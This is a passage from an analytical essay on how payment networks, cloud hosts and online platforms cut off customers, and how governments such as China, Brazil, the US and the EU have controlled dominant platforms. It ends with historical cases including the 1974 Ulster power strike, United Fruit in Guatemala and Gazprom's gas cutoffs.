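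WikiLeaks' supporters eventually found ways around the blockade. In 2012 a French group began taking card payments for WikiLeaks through Carte Bleue, a French card system. The same year, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American charity, started accepting donations on WikiLeaks' behalf.

WikiLeaks also won in court in Iceland. The company DataCell had arranged for Valitor, the Icelandic partner of Visa and Mastercard, to process the donations. Valitor closed the connection without notice on 8 July 2011, as soon as money began to arrive (Daðason 2015, *Wikileaks collectors' request denied*). In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court called the refusal "baseless" and gave Valitor 15 days to resume processing or pay about $6,800 a day (American Banker, *Iceland's Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*). A lower court later ordered Valitor to pay about $10 million for the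 blockade, and the company planned to appeal, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer (*Iceland court orders Visa & Mastercard partner Valitor to pay $10mn*).

The Icelandic courts applied only ordinary contract law in ruling against the local partner of two of the world's largest payment companies. But WikiLeaks waited almost two years for the Supreme Court's judgment, and an organisation with smaller reserves might have closed by then.

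### Parler and Donald Trump

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had about 15 million accounts and rented its servers from AWS. On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol in Washington. Three days later AWS told Parler that it would suspend the site the following night, because Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Apple and Google also dropped Parler's app from their stores.

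Parler sued, saying that the suspension threatened it with "extinction". In the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to make AWS restore the service. Parler thought it should have had 30 days to fix any breach of its contract, but another clause let AWS suspend a customer in breach immediately, and Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules. It admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. It also could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which restrains governments and not private companies. A power company that wanted to disconnect a large customer at a day's notice would have had to satisfy much stricter rules.

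For a while Parler had only a bare-bones website, which depended on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021). It returned in mid-February with a smaller American host, and Apple readmitted the app in May after Parler tightened its moderation. Parler found a substitute host in about five weeks but never regained its momentum.

Having ten drugstores nearby, as in Baldwin's example, doesn't help a customer if all ten ban him. Parler's chief executive said that its suppliers had all abandoned it at once. Trump likewise lost his accounts on the three main platforms within a week of the Capitol riot. His own blog attracted so few readers that he closed it after a month, and Truth Social, the network he founded, opened more than a year after the bans.

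Trump still had the powers of his office until his term ended on 20 January. He could sign orders, issue pardons, command the armed forces and summon television cameras. The platforms wanted him to stop posting messages they thought might incite more violence, and they did not ask for any official act in return for his accounts. They also had much less to fear from him than a year earlier, because he had two weeks left in office and his opponents had just won control of the Senate.

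The bans did not keep Trump out of politics either. Elon Musk restored his Twitter account in November 2022, soon after buying the company, and Meta and YouTube restored his accounts in early 2023. He won the presidency again in 2024.

Trump had sued all three companies over the bans. Meta settled for $25 million in January 2025 and X, formerly Twitter, for about $10 million in February, according to ABC11's *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle Pres. Trump lawsuit*. YouTube settled for $24.5 million in September. PBS NewsHour's *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle lawsuit over Trump’s account suspension* (2025) reports that $22 million of that was for Trump to contribute to the Trust for the National Mall, which was raising money for a new White House ballroom.

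The companies had a good chance of winning these cases. Courts had dismissed similar suits because platforms may decide whom to host, and a judge had thrown out Trump's claim against Twitter in 2022. The sums were also small enough that a company might settle merely to be rid of the case. Meta's $25 million was less than two hours of its revenue. But three companies paid a sitting president for something they had probably been entitled to do, while his administration was deciding how to regulate and prosecute them. This suggests that they needed his goodwill more than he needed his old accounts.

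### Pornhub, Steam and itch.io

Card networks have also changed what websites may sell. On 4 December 2020 a *New York Times* column by Nicholas Kristof described videos of child sexual abuse and rape on Pornhub, then one of the world's most visited pornography sites. Within a week Visa and Mastercard blocked their cards on the site. A few days later Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders, which made up most of its collection. Pornhub could survive without card payments because it earned money from advertising, but performers who sold videos through the site lost income although they had broken no rules.

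Steam, the largest shop for computer games, and itch.io, a much smaller one, came under similar pressure in 2025. On 11 July Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published a letter urging payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games with themes of rape, incest and child abuse. Steam banned some kinds of adult games on 15 July, and itch.io hid all its adult games from searches on 23 July, according to 404 Media.

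Mastercard denied having asked for any of this, saying in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had not evaluated any game and allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, told PC Gamer that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly but had communicated with the banks and processors that handle Steam's payments. The processors had then cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, which covers transactions that are illegal or could damage its brand.

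Both accounts may be true. A card network writes a broad rule and holds banks responsible for the shops they serve. A bank that fears a penalty warns the processor, and the processor warns the shop. Each company has reason to interpret the rule more cautiously than the one before it, so a shop can end up removing lawful games that nobody at Mastercard has looked at.

A shop has little choice but to obey its payment processor. Suppose a shop sells $100 million of games a year, including $2 million of adult games that its processor objects to, and the processor keeps 3% of each sale.

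| | Shop removes the games | Processor drops the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sales the shop loses | $2 million | Up to $100 million |
| Fees the processor loses | $60,000 | Up to $3 million |

If the processor handles billions of dollars in payments for other customers, it can easily afford to lose $3 million. The threat therefore meets the conditions of harm and resolve, although the shop may still receive another list of unwanted games next year. A government is rarely in the shop's position, because it can make the processor lose far more than one customer's fees.

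A platform's size made some difference. In its *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explained that it had "limited ability to 'push back'" because it was small, and that losing PayPal would stop it from paying many of its creators. GamingOnLinux reported in *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) that the site began restoring free adult games about a week later but kept paid ones hidden while it looked for other processors. Steam, which sold far more games, also gave in after trying to argue with the processors.

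### Who was using whom

The companies that cut off service were often doing what somebody else wanted.

| Who lost service | Who had pressed for it | What the companies wanted |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks | American officials and politicians | To end the relationship |
| Parler | Politicians, the public and some Amazon employees | Faster removal of violent posts |
| Donald Trump | Politicians, the public and some of the platforms' own employees | An end to posts that might incite violence |
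| Pornhub | A newspaper columnist and campaigners | Removal of unlawful videos |
| Makers of adult games | Collective Shout | Removal of certain games |

None of the companies asked a government for a law, an appointment or a dropped prosecution. Apart from the break with WikiLeaks, their demands concerned how customers used the service. Power over how customers use a service can matter a great deal politically when the service carries political speech, but it is much narrower than a general power to give orders.

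Collective Shout owned no payment system, but it got two shops to change their catalogues in less than two weeks. The processors risked bad publicity if they kept the games, and would have lost little by dropping them. A company in that position can seem very powerful to the customer it cuts off and still be easy for outsiders to pressure.

Public officials can put more pressure on companies than campaigners can. The American constitution stops officials from punishing most speech, but a company can drop a customer for almost any reason, so an official may try to get a company to do what the state cannot. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted Amazon before it stopped hosting WikiLeaks, although Amazon said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms. PayPal cited a State Department letter that called the publication illegal, though no court had ruled that it was.

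American courts have since limited such pressure. *Backpage v. Dart* (2015) concerned Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, who accused the classified advertising website Backpage of promoting prostitution. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery, demanding that they stop serving Backpage and hinting at legal trouble if they did not. Both stopped within days. Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court compared this tactic to killing someone by cutting off their oxygen instead of shooting them, and the court ordered Dart to stop threatening the card companies. The order did not require the companies to resume serving Backpage.

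In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an official may criticise a group and encourage others to shun it, but may not use a regulator's powers to coerce them into doing so. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, had sued Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York. The NRA alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also sent guidance urging companies to consider the reputational risks of working with the NRA. The justices held that, if the NRA's account was true, she had violated its right to free speech. In 2025, however, an appeals court decided that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

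These judgments restrain the official more than the company. They also depend on evidence of a threat, and a well-informed bank may do what the government wants without being threatened. The rule of anticipated reactions applies again, but here the company is anticipating the government.

### The International Criminal Court's email

Officials don't need to hint when they can lawfully order a company to cut off a customer. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and its former defence minister. The sanctions made it a crime for American companies to provide him with most services. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

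Microsoft disputed reports that it had cut off the court, saying that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. It did not say exactly who had closed his account. Even in Microsoft's version of events, an official of an institution with about 125 member countries lost a basic work tool because of a decision in Washington.

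Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, came under sanctions in August 2025. He told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that he could hardly use bank cards, even in Europe. Even with a European bank and card, a payment often depends on an American network.

This is the strongest example here of a platform being used against a public authority, and the United States held the political power. Microsoft sells to governments across Europe and had good commercial reasons not to frighten them. Only weeks earlier, it had promised to take legal action against any order to suspend its cloud services there. The US government could still make it put its commercial interests second, much as it had made Visa and Mastercard stop serving several Russian banks in 2014. Like Russia, the court responded by looking for a substitute, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it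 would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

### The American order on banking services

Conservatives in the United States had complained for years that banks closed accounts for political reasons, which they called debanking. On 7 August 2025 Trump signed an executive order against it, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025). The order applies when a bank or other financial company restricts a customer's services because of the customer's political or religious beliefs, or because it dislikes the customer's lawful business for political reasons. Trump blamed both banks and regulators, and accused the regulators of pushing banks to drop lawful customers in disfavoured industries.

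President Trump gave bank regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance. That guidance had let examiners criticise a bank for serving a customer who might attract bad publicity, even if the customer was likely to repay a loan. He also told the Small Business Administration, which guarantees loans, to make its lenders look for customers they had wrongly refused and offer to take them back.

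Officials then extended the policy to payment companies. In March 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, warned the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard that it could be illegal to cut off customers in ways that violate the companies' terms of service or customers' reasonable expectations (FTC). He also told Mastercard not to tolerate unlawful debanking by companies that use its network. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* points out that this nearly describes what happened to Steam, although the FTC was not trying to protect adult games.

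In April two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted a final rule that bars them from penalising banks over reputation risk. It also bars them from encouraging banks to close accounts because of a customer's views or protected speech (OCC, 2026). The rule therefore restricts the kind of pressure the NRA had complained about.

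The OCC published its review of the nine largest national banks on 14 October 2026. After examining nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents, it concluded that vague policies on reputation had limited some customers' access to banking. Restricted industries included coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets (National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*). WePay, a payment processor owned by JPMorgan Chase, had closed the accounts of several merchants who sold Trump merchandise, but some banks had also turned away Democratic-leaning organisations (CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says*).

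The president ordered the review after announcing what the banks had done wrong, so its findings call for some care. The OCC could not say how common debanking was, and it did not claim that the banks had necessarily broken the law. Still, it found that the banks had adopted their restrictions under pressure from Congress, shareholders, activists, and state and local officials, which fits the other cases. Many dropped outright bans on certain industries in 2023 and 2024, after states such as Florida passed laws requiring fair access. By the time the OCC published the review, all nine had adopted or revised policies on fair access.

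These nine banks hold a large share of Americans' deposits, and the country could hardly function for a week if they all closed. Yet they tightened their rules when officials and activists wanted some customers gone, and loosened them when other officials wanted those customers back. There is no sign they threatened to withhold services from either group of officials. Most of the customers in dispute brought in little money, so the banks might have objected more if the rules had cost them more.

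The new policy gives customers less protection than a utility's duty to serve. Holland & Knight's *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters To Payment Industry* (2026) notes that financial institutions are not public utilities and that their contracts usually give them wide discretion to drop customers. The FTC's warning rests partly on those same contracts. The OCC doubted that the banks' new policies would do much to limit subjective judgements about reputation. A customer whom no official wants to defend may still have to look for another processor, as itch.io did. Guillou cannot expect help from an American order on fair banking, because the US government sanctioned him.

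## How governments reasserted control over dominant technology platforms

American officials got nine large banks to change how they treated customers without closing or seizing any of them. Governments have gone much further against some technology platforms, blocking whole services and pushing out owners. One explanation is that when millions of people depend on a platform, officials have more reason to worry about what its owner might do, and more voters will support them if they step in. People's dependence on the platform would then help create the controls that stop its owner from gaining political power.

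If this is right, the platforms that people would find hardest to replace should face the harshest measures.

### What a government can do to a platform

The table lists the main instruments, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Instrument | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The company pays and carries on | China's fine on Alibaba |
| Licence | The company needs permission to operate, and officials can attach conditions | China's financial licensing of Ant |
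| Forced change of business | Officials tell the company how its service must work | The EU's orders to Google |
| State shareholding with special rights | A state body buys a small stake that comes with a board seat or a veto | A 1% stake in a ByteDance company in China |
| Blocking | Internet providers or app stores must cut off access | Brazil's block on X |
| Forced sale | The owner must sell or leave the country | The American law on TikTok |

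A firm backed by China's internet regulator got a board seat with its 1% stake in Douyin Information Service, which holds licences to some of ByteDance's core Chinese technology, according to Legis1. A stake that small would normally give its owner almost no say. Investors often call this kind of special shareholding a golden share.

Blocking is the only one of the six that is meant to stop the service. A government that blocks a service imposes the same loss on its own citizens as the operator would by withdrawing it.

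### Jack Ma, Ant and Alibaba

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. It also arranged loans, which banks mostly funded. In late October 2020 it was about to hold the largest share sale in history, raising about $37 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong.

On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, told a summit attended by senior regulators that their rules were stifling innovation and that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020, *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth and took Ant's mega IPO*). He wanted lenders to judge borrowers by data about them instead of by their collateral, according to the transcript in The Asset.

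Regulators summoned Ma and two of Ant's executives on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange halted the sale. It said that changes in financial technology regulation might leave Ant unable to meet the listing requirements (Shi, 2020, *Ant Group's IPO suspended*).

Regulators had published draft rules on the day they met Ma that would require online lenders to provide at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant had kept only about 2% of its loans on its own books, so it might need much more of its own money to make the same joint loans.

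The economist Shang-Jin Wei, in *Use Ant Group's IPO Suspension to Reflect* (2020), read the suspension as an assertion of authority, possibly in response to the speech. Chandler and McGregor, in *Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face* (2020), thought that wounded pride was only part of the reason. Both readings are plausible. Regulators had good reason to worry about a company that collected fees on loans while banks bore most of the losses, and they are unlikely to have worked out such detailed rules in nine days. But they had approved the share sale as recently as October, so the speech seems to explain the timing better than the rules themselves.

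Officials next raided Alibaba, on 24 December 2020, and on 10 April 2021 the market regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for making merchants sell only on its platform. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China (Xinhua, *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct*, 2021) and about 12% of a year's net income (Bloomberg News, *China fines Alibaba record US$2.8B after monopoly probe*, 2021). The regulator announced it four days after presenting its charges, because Alibaba had waived its right to comment, offer a defence or ask for a hearing (Svetlicinii, *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, 2021). Alibaba also had to confirm its compliance for three years (Slaughter and May, *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine*). Two days after the fine, Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision.

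Didi, China's dominant ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after officials suggested it wait. Within days the internet regulator stopped it from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. Existing customers could still book rides. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, after its shares lost more than 80% of their value. A month later the regulator fined it 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws.

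In January 2023 Ant Group announced that Jack Ma would give up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. That July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan.

The campaign was expensive. Investors had valued Ant at over $300 billion before the halted sale, but its 2023 offer to buy back shares valued it at less than $80 billion. Alibaba's market value fell from over $800 billion in October 2020 to under $200 billion two years later. Lockdowns, a property slump and American threats to delist Chinese companies also drove share prices down. Venture capital investment in China dropped steeply too, though it also fell elsewhere as interest rates rose.

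The government then became friendlier. It let Didi register new users again in January 2023, and in August 2024 the market regulator announced that Alibaba had completed its three years of corrections. In February 2025 Xi Jinping, China's leader, met entrepreneurs including Ma, and a law to promote private business took effect in May. China needed these companies for growth and for its technological competition with the United States, so their importance probably helped them in the end, although Ma did not regain control of Ant.

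Alipay kept working throughout, and neither Ant nor Alibaba is known to have threatened to shut it down. Such a threat would have been reckless because the state had power over Ma, the managers, the banks and the licences.

### Brazil's block on X

X had far less in Brazil for the state to seize. In 2024 it refused orders from Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, to suspend accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. It closed its Brazilian office on 17 August, saying that he had threatened to arrest its representative. Brazilian law requires such companies to have a local representative, and on 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X, which had about 20 million Brazilian users. He also set a daily fine of 50,000 reais (roughly $9,000) for anyone who used a virtual private network to get around the block.

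Brazilian Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes froze the local bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to collect X's unpaid fines. He treated X and Starlink as one group because Elon Musk controlled both. Many lawyers objected that the companies had different shareholders.

Starlink at first refused to block X until it got its money back. It gave in within days, since the telecommunications regulator could have revoked its licence. It had over 200,000 customers in Brazil, some of them in parts of the Amazon with no other good connection, but it offered to serve them free of charge if it could not collect payments. (It has behaved differently in wartime Ukraine.)

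The court took about 18 million reais from the two companies' accounts in September. X then appointed a representative, suspended the accounts and paid the remaining fines, and Moraes let it return on 8 October. By then, more than two million people had joined the rival network Bluesky.

The strongest pressure on Brazil came later, from the US government rather than from an operator threatening to withdraw a service. In July 2025 President Trump imposed a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, and his administration sanctioned Moraes. Trump complained about orders against American platforms and demanded an end to the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's former president. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September anyway.

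### The sale of TikTok

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the American version of the app by 19 January 2025 or face a ban. Lawmakers feared that China's government could obtain data on Americans or influence which videos they saw.

The law did not depend on ByteDance's cooperation, because it applied to companies in the United States that distributed or hosted the app. They faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for the app's 170 million American users.

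In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld the law that threatened to shut down TikTok in the US, two days before the law's deadline. The Court wrote that the app's "scale and susceptibility to foreign adversary control", together with the data it collected, justified treating it differently from other platforms, as Bloomberg's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* reports.

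TikTok shut down the night before the deadline. It came back the next day, after Trump, who was about to take office, promised to delay enforcement. He then postponed enforcement repeatedly for a year, although both parties had supported the law. The shutdown may have put pressure on him, but he had already promised to save the app and had credited it with helping him reach young voters. TikTok was also asking only to stay in business, not for a concession on an unrelated matter.

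The sale of TikTok's American business closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX together own 45% of the new company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept just under 20%, the most the law allowed. The deal valued the new company at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think TikTok earns from American advertising in a year.

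The TikTok deal fell short of confiscation because ByteDance still controls the app's American advertising and shopping businesses (NDTV Profit's *TikTok To Pay $400 Million To Settle DOJ Child Privacy Case*) and licenses the recommendation algorithm to the new company. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, points out that the arrangement resembles one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

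FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the licence may break the 2024 law, which bars cooperation with ByteDance on operating the algorithm. In May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained that the new company had disclosed little about its safeguards. The US Department of Justice (2026) concluded in July that the company operates independently of ByteDance and has revised the algorithm. On that basis, the White House lifted a ban on TikTok on federal employees' devices.

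### Google and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates companies more strictly when many people and businesses use their services. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if, for three years, one of its services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company also meets a threshold for turnover or market value. Gatekeepers have duties that smaller rivals do not, such as ranking competitors' services fairly. Most gatekeepers are American, but they also include ByteDance and the Dutch-based travel site Booking.

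In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere (European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026)).

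The fine was about one day's revenue for Alphabet, Google's parent, which takes in more than $400 billion a year. The accompanying order matters more. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties of up to 5% of Alphabet's daily revenue, about $55 million, for each day of delay.

Google agreed to change its search results but complained that the new version would be worse for Europeans, according to Engadget's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines*. Wisconsin's railroads also blamed the law for bad service in the 1870s. Google may be right, though, that some users preferred the old results. Two other orders from July require Google to open Android features to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors. Google has asked an EU court to annul both (Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026)).

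The EU's process is slow. The Commission took 28 months from opening its investigation to fining Google, while China took less than four months from the raid on Alibaba to the fine. Google's appeals against an earlier fine, imposed in 2018 under ordinary competition law, lasted until July 2026, when the EU's highest court confirmed a penalty of about €4.1 billion (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026)).

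The American government has taken Google's side. Two days before the July fine, news broke that members of Congress had asked Trump for a trade investigation of the EU's technology rules (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The day after the fine, Trump said his administration was launching a trade investigation into European trade practices, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. In late November the US trade office was still preparing a case on the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report relayed by the Korean broadcaster SBS. The office proposed new tariffs on the EU on 25 November, but these were over excess manufacturing capacity (National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*).

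These threats did not stop the Commission from fining Google. The act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, so the threats may have kept the fine low, but outsiders cannot easily tell. Similar pressure worked on Canada, which dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

### Does importance attract control?

A platform's importance clearly attracts government attention. The EU's thresholds are explicitly based on it, the US Supreme Court justices cited TikTok's scale, and *Enforcing Anti-Monopoly Law Against Big Tech in China* (Lu and Zhang, 2021) describes growing official concern about the economic power and influence of China's large technology companies.

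People's dependence on a platform is a poor predictor of how harshly a government will control it. Google Search is probably harder for Europeans to replace than X was for Brazilians, but the EU fined Google while Brazil blocked X. YouTube has more American users than TikTok, but Congress ordered TikTok's owner to sell it or face a ban and has not done the same to YouTube. In September 2025, an American judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

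Other explanations fit these differences better. The obvious one for TikTok is **ownership by a company from a rival country**. **Defiance** fits X, because larger platforms in Brazil obeyed the court and stayed online. It also helps to explain why China treated Alibaba and Ant more harshly than Tencent, whose WeChat app was at least as important to daily life. Tencent's founder stayed quiet and kept control of his company, which received much smaller fines. **Political rivalry** may also have mattered. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that some of Ant's investors had links to families that could challenge Xi.

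China's campaign also reached companies that were easy to replace. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which wiped out most of a large industry. Parents could hire private tutors instead, so dependence on any one tutoring company cannot explain the ban.

Public dependence on a platform can even protect it from a long block. Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp three times in 2015 and 2016 for failing to hand over users' messages or data. Higher courts lifted each block within about a day, partly because it hurt millions of people who had done nothing wrong. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with the government. The platforms made no threat, but protesters who were also angry about corruption filled the streets. Police killed at least 19 people in one day, and the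 government lifted the block that night. The prime minister resigned the next day.

A Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *US lifts TikTok federal-device ban, highlighting platform's enduring US appeal* similarly attributes TikTok's survival to the creators and businesses that rely on it. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has reason to play down the forced sale, but Trump's year of delays gives the argument some support.

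A government is more likely to want control of an important platform, but interrupting the service does more harm when people depend on it. Governments therefore have good reason to regulate such a platform or change its owner while keeping it running, as happened with Alipay and TikTok. A platform that people can do without for six weeks, like X, is easier to block.

A government also needs a way to put pressure on the company. China had power over everything that mattered to Ant. The United States could threaten the American companies that delivered TikTok to users, and the EU has about 450 million consumers whom Google does not want to lose. Brazil had to use Starlink's money to collect X's fines, and Nepal could do little except block platforms. A small country that depends heavily on a foreign platform may want control as much as the EU does but never get it, and studies of famous crackdowns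 rarely include such countries.

### Control by the state is also power

Critics object that these measures transfer a platform's power to officials, who already have courts and police. In Brazil, one judge could cut off a network used by 20 million people, although four of his colleagues soon endorsed the order. A board seat at a media company lets a Chinese official influence what people see without passing a law. In the United States, the president put off a law he did not want to enforce, then helped choose TikTok's new owners. The investors were due to pay the government a fee of about $10 billion for the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US to Receive $10 Billion Fee for TikTok Deal, WSJ Reports* (2026). Government stakes in AI companies raise the same worry.

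The objection is strongest where nobody can effectively challenge the officials. Google can spend eight years appealing against a fine, which frustrates its competitors but also forces the European Commission to defend its reasons before judges. In China, Alibaba did not even ask for a hearing. China is the clearest case of a state controlling companies that a billion people depend on, and also the one where users have the least protection from the state.

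## Cases in which control of a service did bend a government

Alibaba paid its fine and ByteDance sold most of its stake in American TikTok, but operators have sometimes prevailed against governments. Most of these successes do not meet the test for political power, because the government made concessions only about the service itself or because another state forced it to give in. The clearest exception is the 1974 strike in Northern Ireland.

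### Ulster, May 1974

In January 1974 unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, began to share power there with nationalists, who mostly want a united Ireland. Their government, the Executive, depended on the Sunningdale Agreement, which also provided for a Council of Ireland with ministers from Dublin. Many unionists saw the council as a step towards a united Ireland. In the British general election that February, opponents of the agreement won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats.

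On 14 May the regional assembly voted to stand by the agreement. The Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant trade unionists, called a general strike and demanded new elections. Many people went to work on the first day, until paramilitaries blocked roads and threatened workers. The strikers were strongest in the power stations. Most of the staff at Ballylumford, the largest, were Protestants who supported the strike or would not oppose it. They cut output in stages, which closed factories and left homes without electricity for hours at a time, but they kept some supply for essential users.

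The state already owned the power stations, so seizing them would have gained it nothing. Britain had thousands of soldiers in Northern Ireland and declared a state of emergency on 19 May. But the army had too few people who could run a large power station, and the engineers still at work were likely to leave if soldiers came in. No cable connected Northern Ireland to the grid in Great Britain.

On 27 May soldiers took over some petrol stations, and the strikers replied that the army could run all the other essential services too. Officials feared that the electricity supply would fail completely and that sewage would flood parts of Belfast once the pumps stopped. Brian Faulkner, the unionist who led the Executive, wanted to talk to the strikers, but the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland refused. Faulkner and his unionist colleagues resigned on 28 May, two weeks after the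 strike was called, and the Executive collapsed. Northern Ireland did not have another power-sharing government until December 1999.

Of the cases here, this one best meets the test. The strikers wanted to bring down a constitutional settlement, a goal unrelated to their pay or the price of electricity. The British government opposed them and lost.

The Executive might have fallen anyway, since it had already lost most unionist voters and the roadblocks did a lot of damage on their own. A second strike gives some idea of how much the electricity mattered. In May 1977 the unionist politician Ian Paisley and his allies called another general strike to demand tougher security policies and a return to majority rule. The workers at Ballylumford voted not to join, the power stayed on, and the strike ended in under two weeks without winning either demand. The comparison is suggestive at best, because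 unionists were also more divided in 1977 and had no Executive to bring down.

Even in 1974, the strikers brought down the Executive but gained little else. The British government then ruled Northern Ireland directly and refused to restore the unionist majority rule that many strikers wanted.

### United Fruit in Guatemala

Few utilities have had as much control over a country as the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower, had over Guatemala. It was the country's largest landowner. It also owned over 40% of the railway company that ran nearly all of Guatemala's track and controlled the pier at Puerto Barrios, the only important port on the Atlantic side. Coffee growers who wanted to ship their crop east had little choice but to pay what the railway charged.

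Early governments treated the company generously. In 1930 it promised to build a Pacific port, which would have taken traffic away from the railway, but in 1936 the dictator Jorge Ubico released it from that promise. The favour concerned the company's own business, and Ubico welcomed foreign investors anyway, so it is poor evidence that he feared losing the trains.

Jacobo Árbenz, who became president in 1951, tried to make Guatemala less dependent on United Fruit. He planned a highway to the Atlantic, a public port near Puerto Barrios and a state hydroelectric plant. In 1952 he also introduced a land reform that let the state buy uncultivated land at the value its owner had declared for tax. The state took roughly 400,000 acres from United Fruit. It offered a little over $600,000 in bonds for the first large tract, but the US State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's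 behalf.

The company recovered its land through an American covert operation, not through its control of the railway and the port. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) armed a small rebel force, which invaded on 18 June 1954, and Árbenz resigned nine days later because his army would not fight. Many officers expected American troops to follow if the rebels lost. The new government gave the land back.

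Historians disagree about how much United Fruit had to do with the coup against Árbenz in Guatemala. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer (1982), in *Bitter Fruit*, stress the company's lobbying and connections. The US secretary of state and his brother, who ran the CIA, had both worked for a law firm that represented it. Piero Gleijeses (1991), in *Shattered Hope*, thinks fear of communism would have led Washington to act anyway, since several of Árbenz's closest advisers were communists. One of those advisers later said that the Americans would have overthrown the government even if Guatemala had grown no bananas.

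Five days after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, and the company eventually agreed to give up its railway shares and part of its banana business. This supports Gleijeses, because a government that had staged a coup mainly to please the company would hardly have sued it. The company's lobbying may still have made officials quicker to see Árbenz as a communist.

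On either account, Guatemala's dependence on the trains and the port did not bring down its government. United Fruit is a much better example of a company getting help from a powerful home state than of an operator ruling through its service.

### Gazprom's customers

Gazprom, Russia's main gas exporter, belongs mostly to the Russian state. On 1 January 2009 it stopped supplying Ukraine after a dispute over debts and the 2009 price. Most of the EU's Russian gas crossed Ukraine, and from 7 January none of it arrived for almost two weeks. Bulgaria and Slovakia had hardly any other source, so factories closed there and some Bulgarian homes lost their heating. On 19 January Ukraine agreed to a ten-year contract that tied the gas price to the oil price.

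At first this was only a commercial victory, but Ukraine soon struggled to pay for its gas. In April 2010 its president, Viktor Yanukovych, extended Russia's lease on the naval base at Sevastopol by 25 years, until 2042. In return Russia lowered the gas price by up to $100 per thousand cubic metres, or about 30%.

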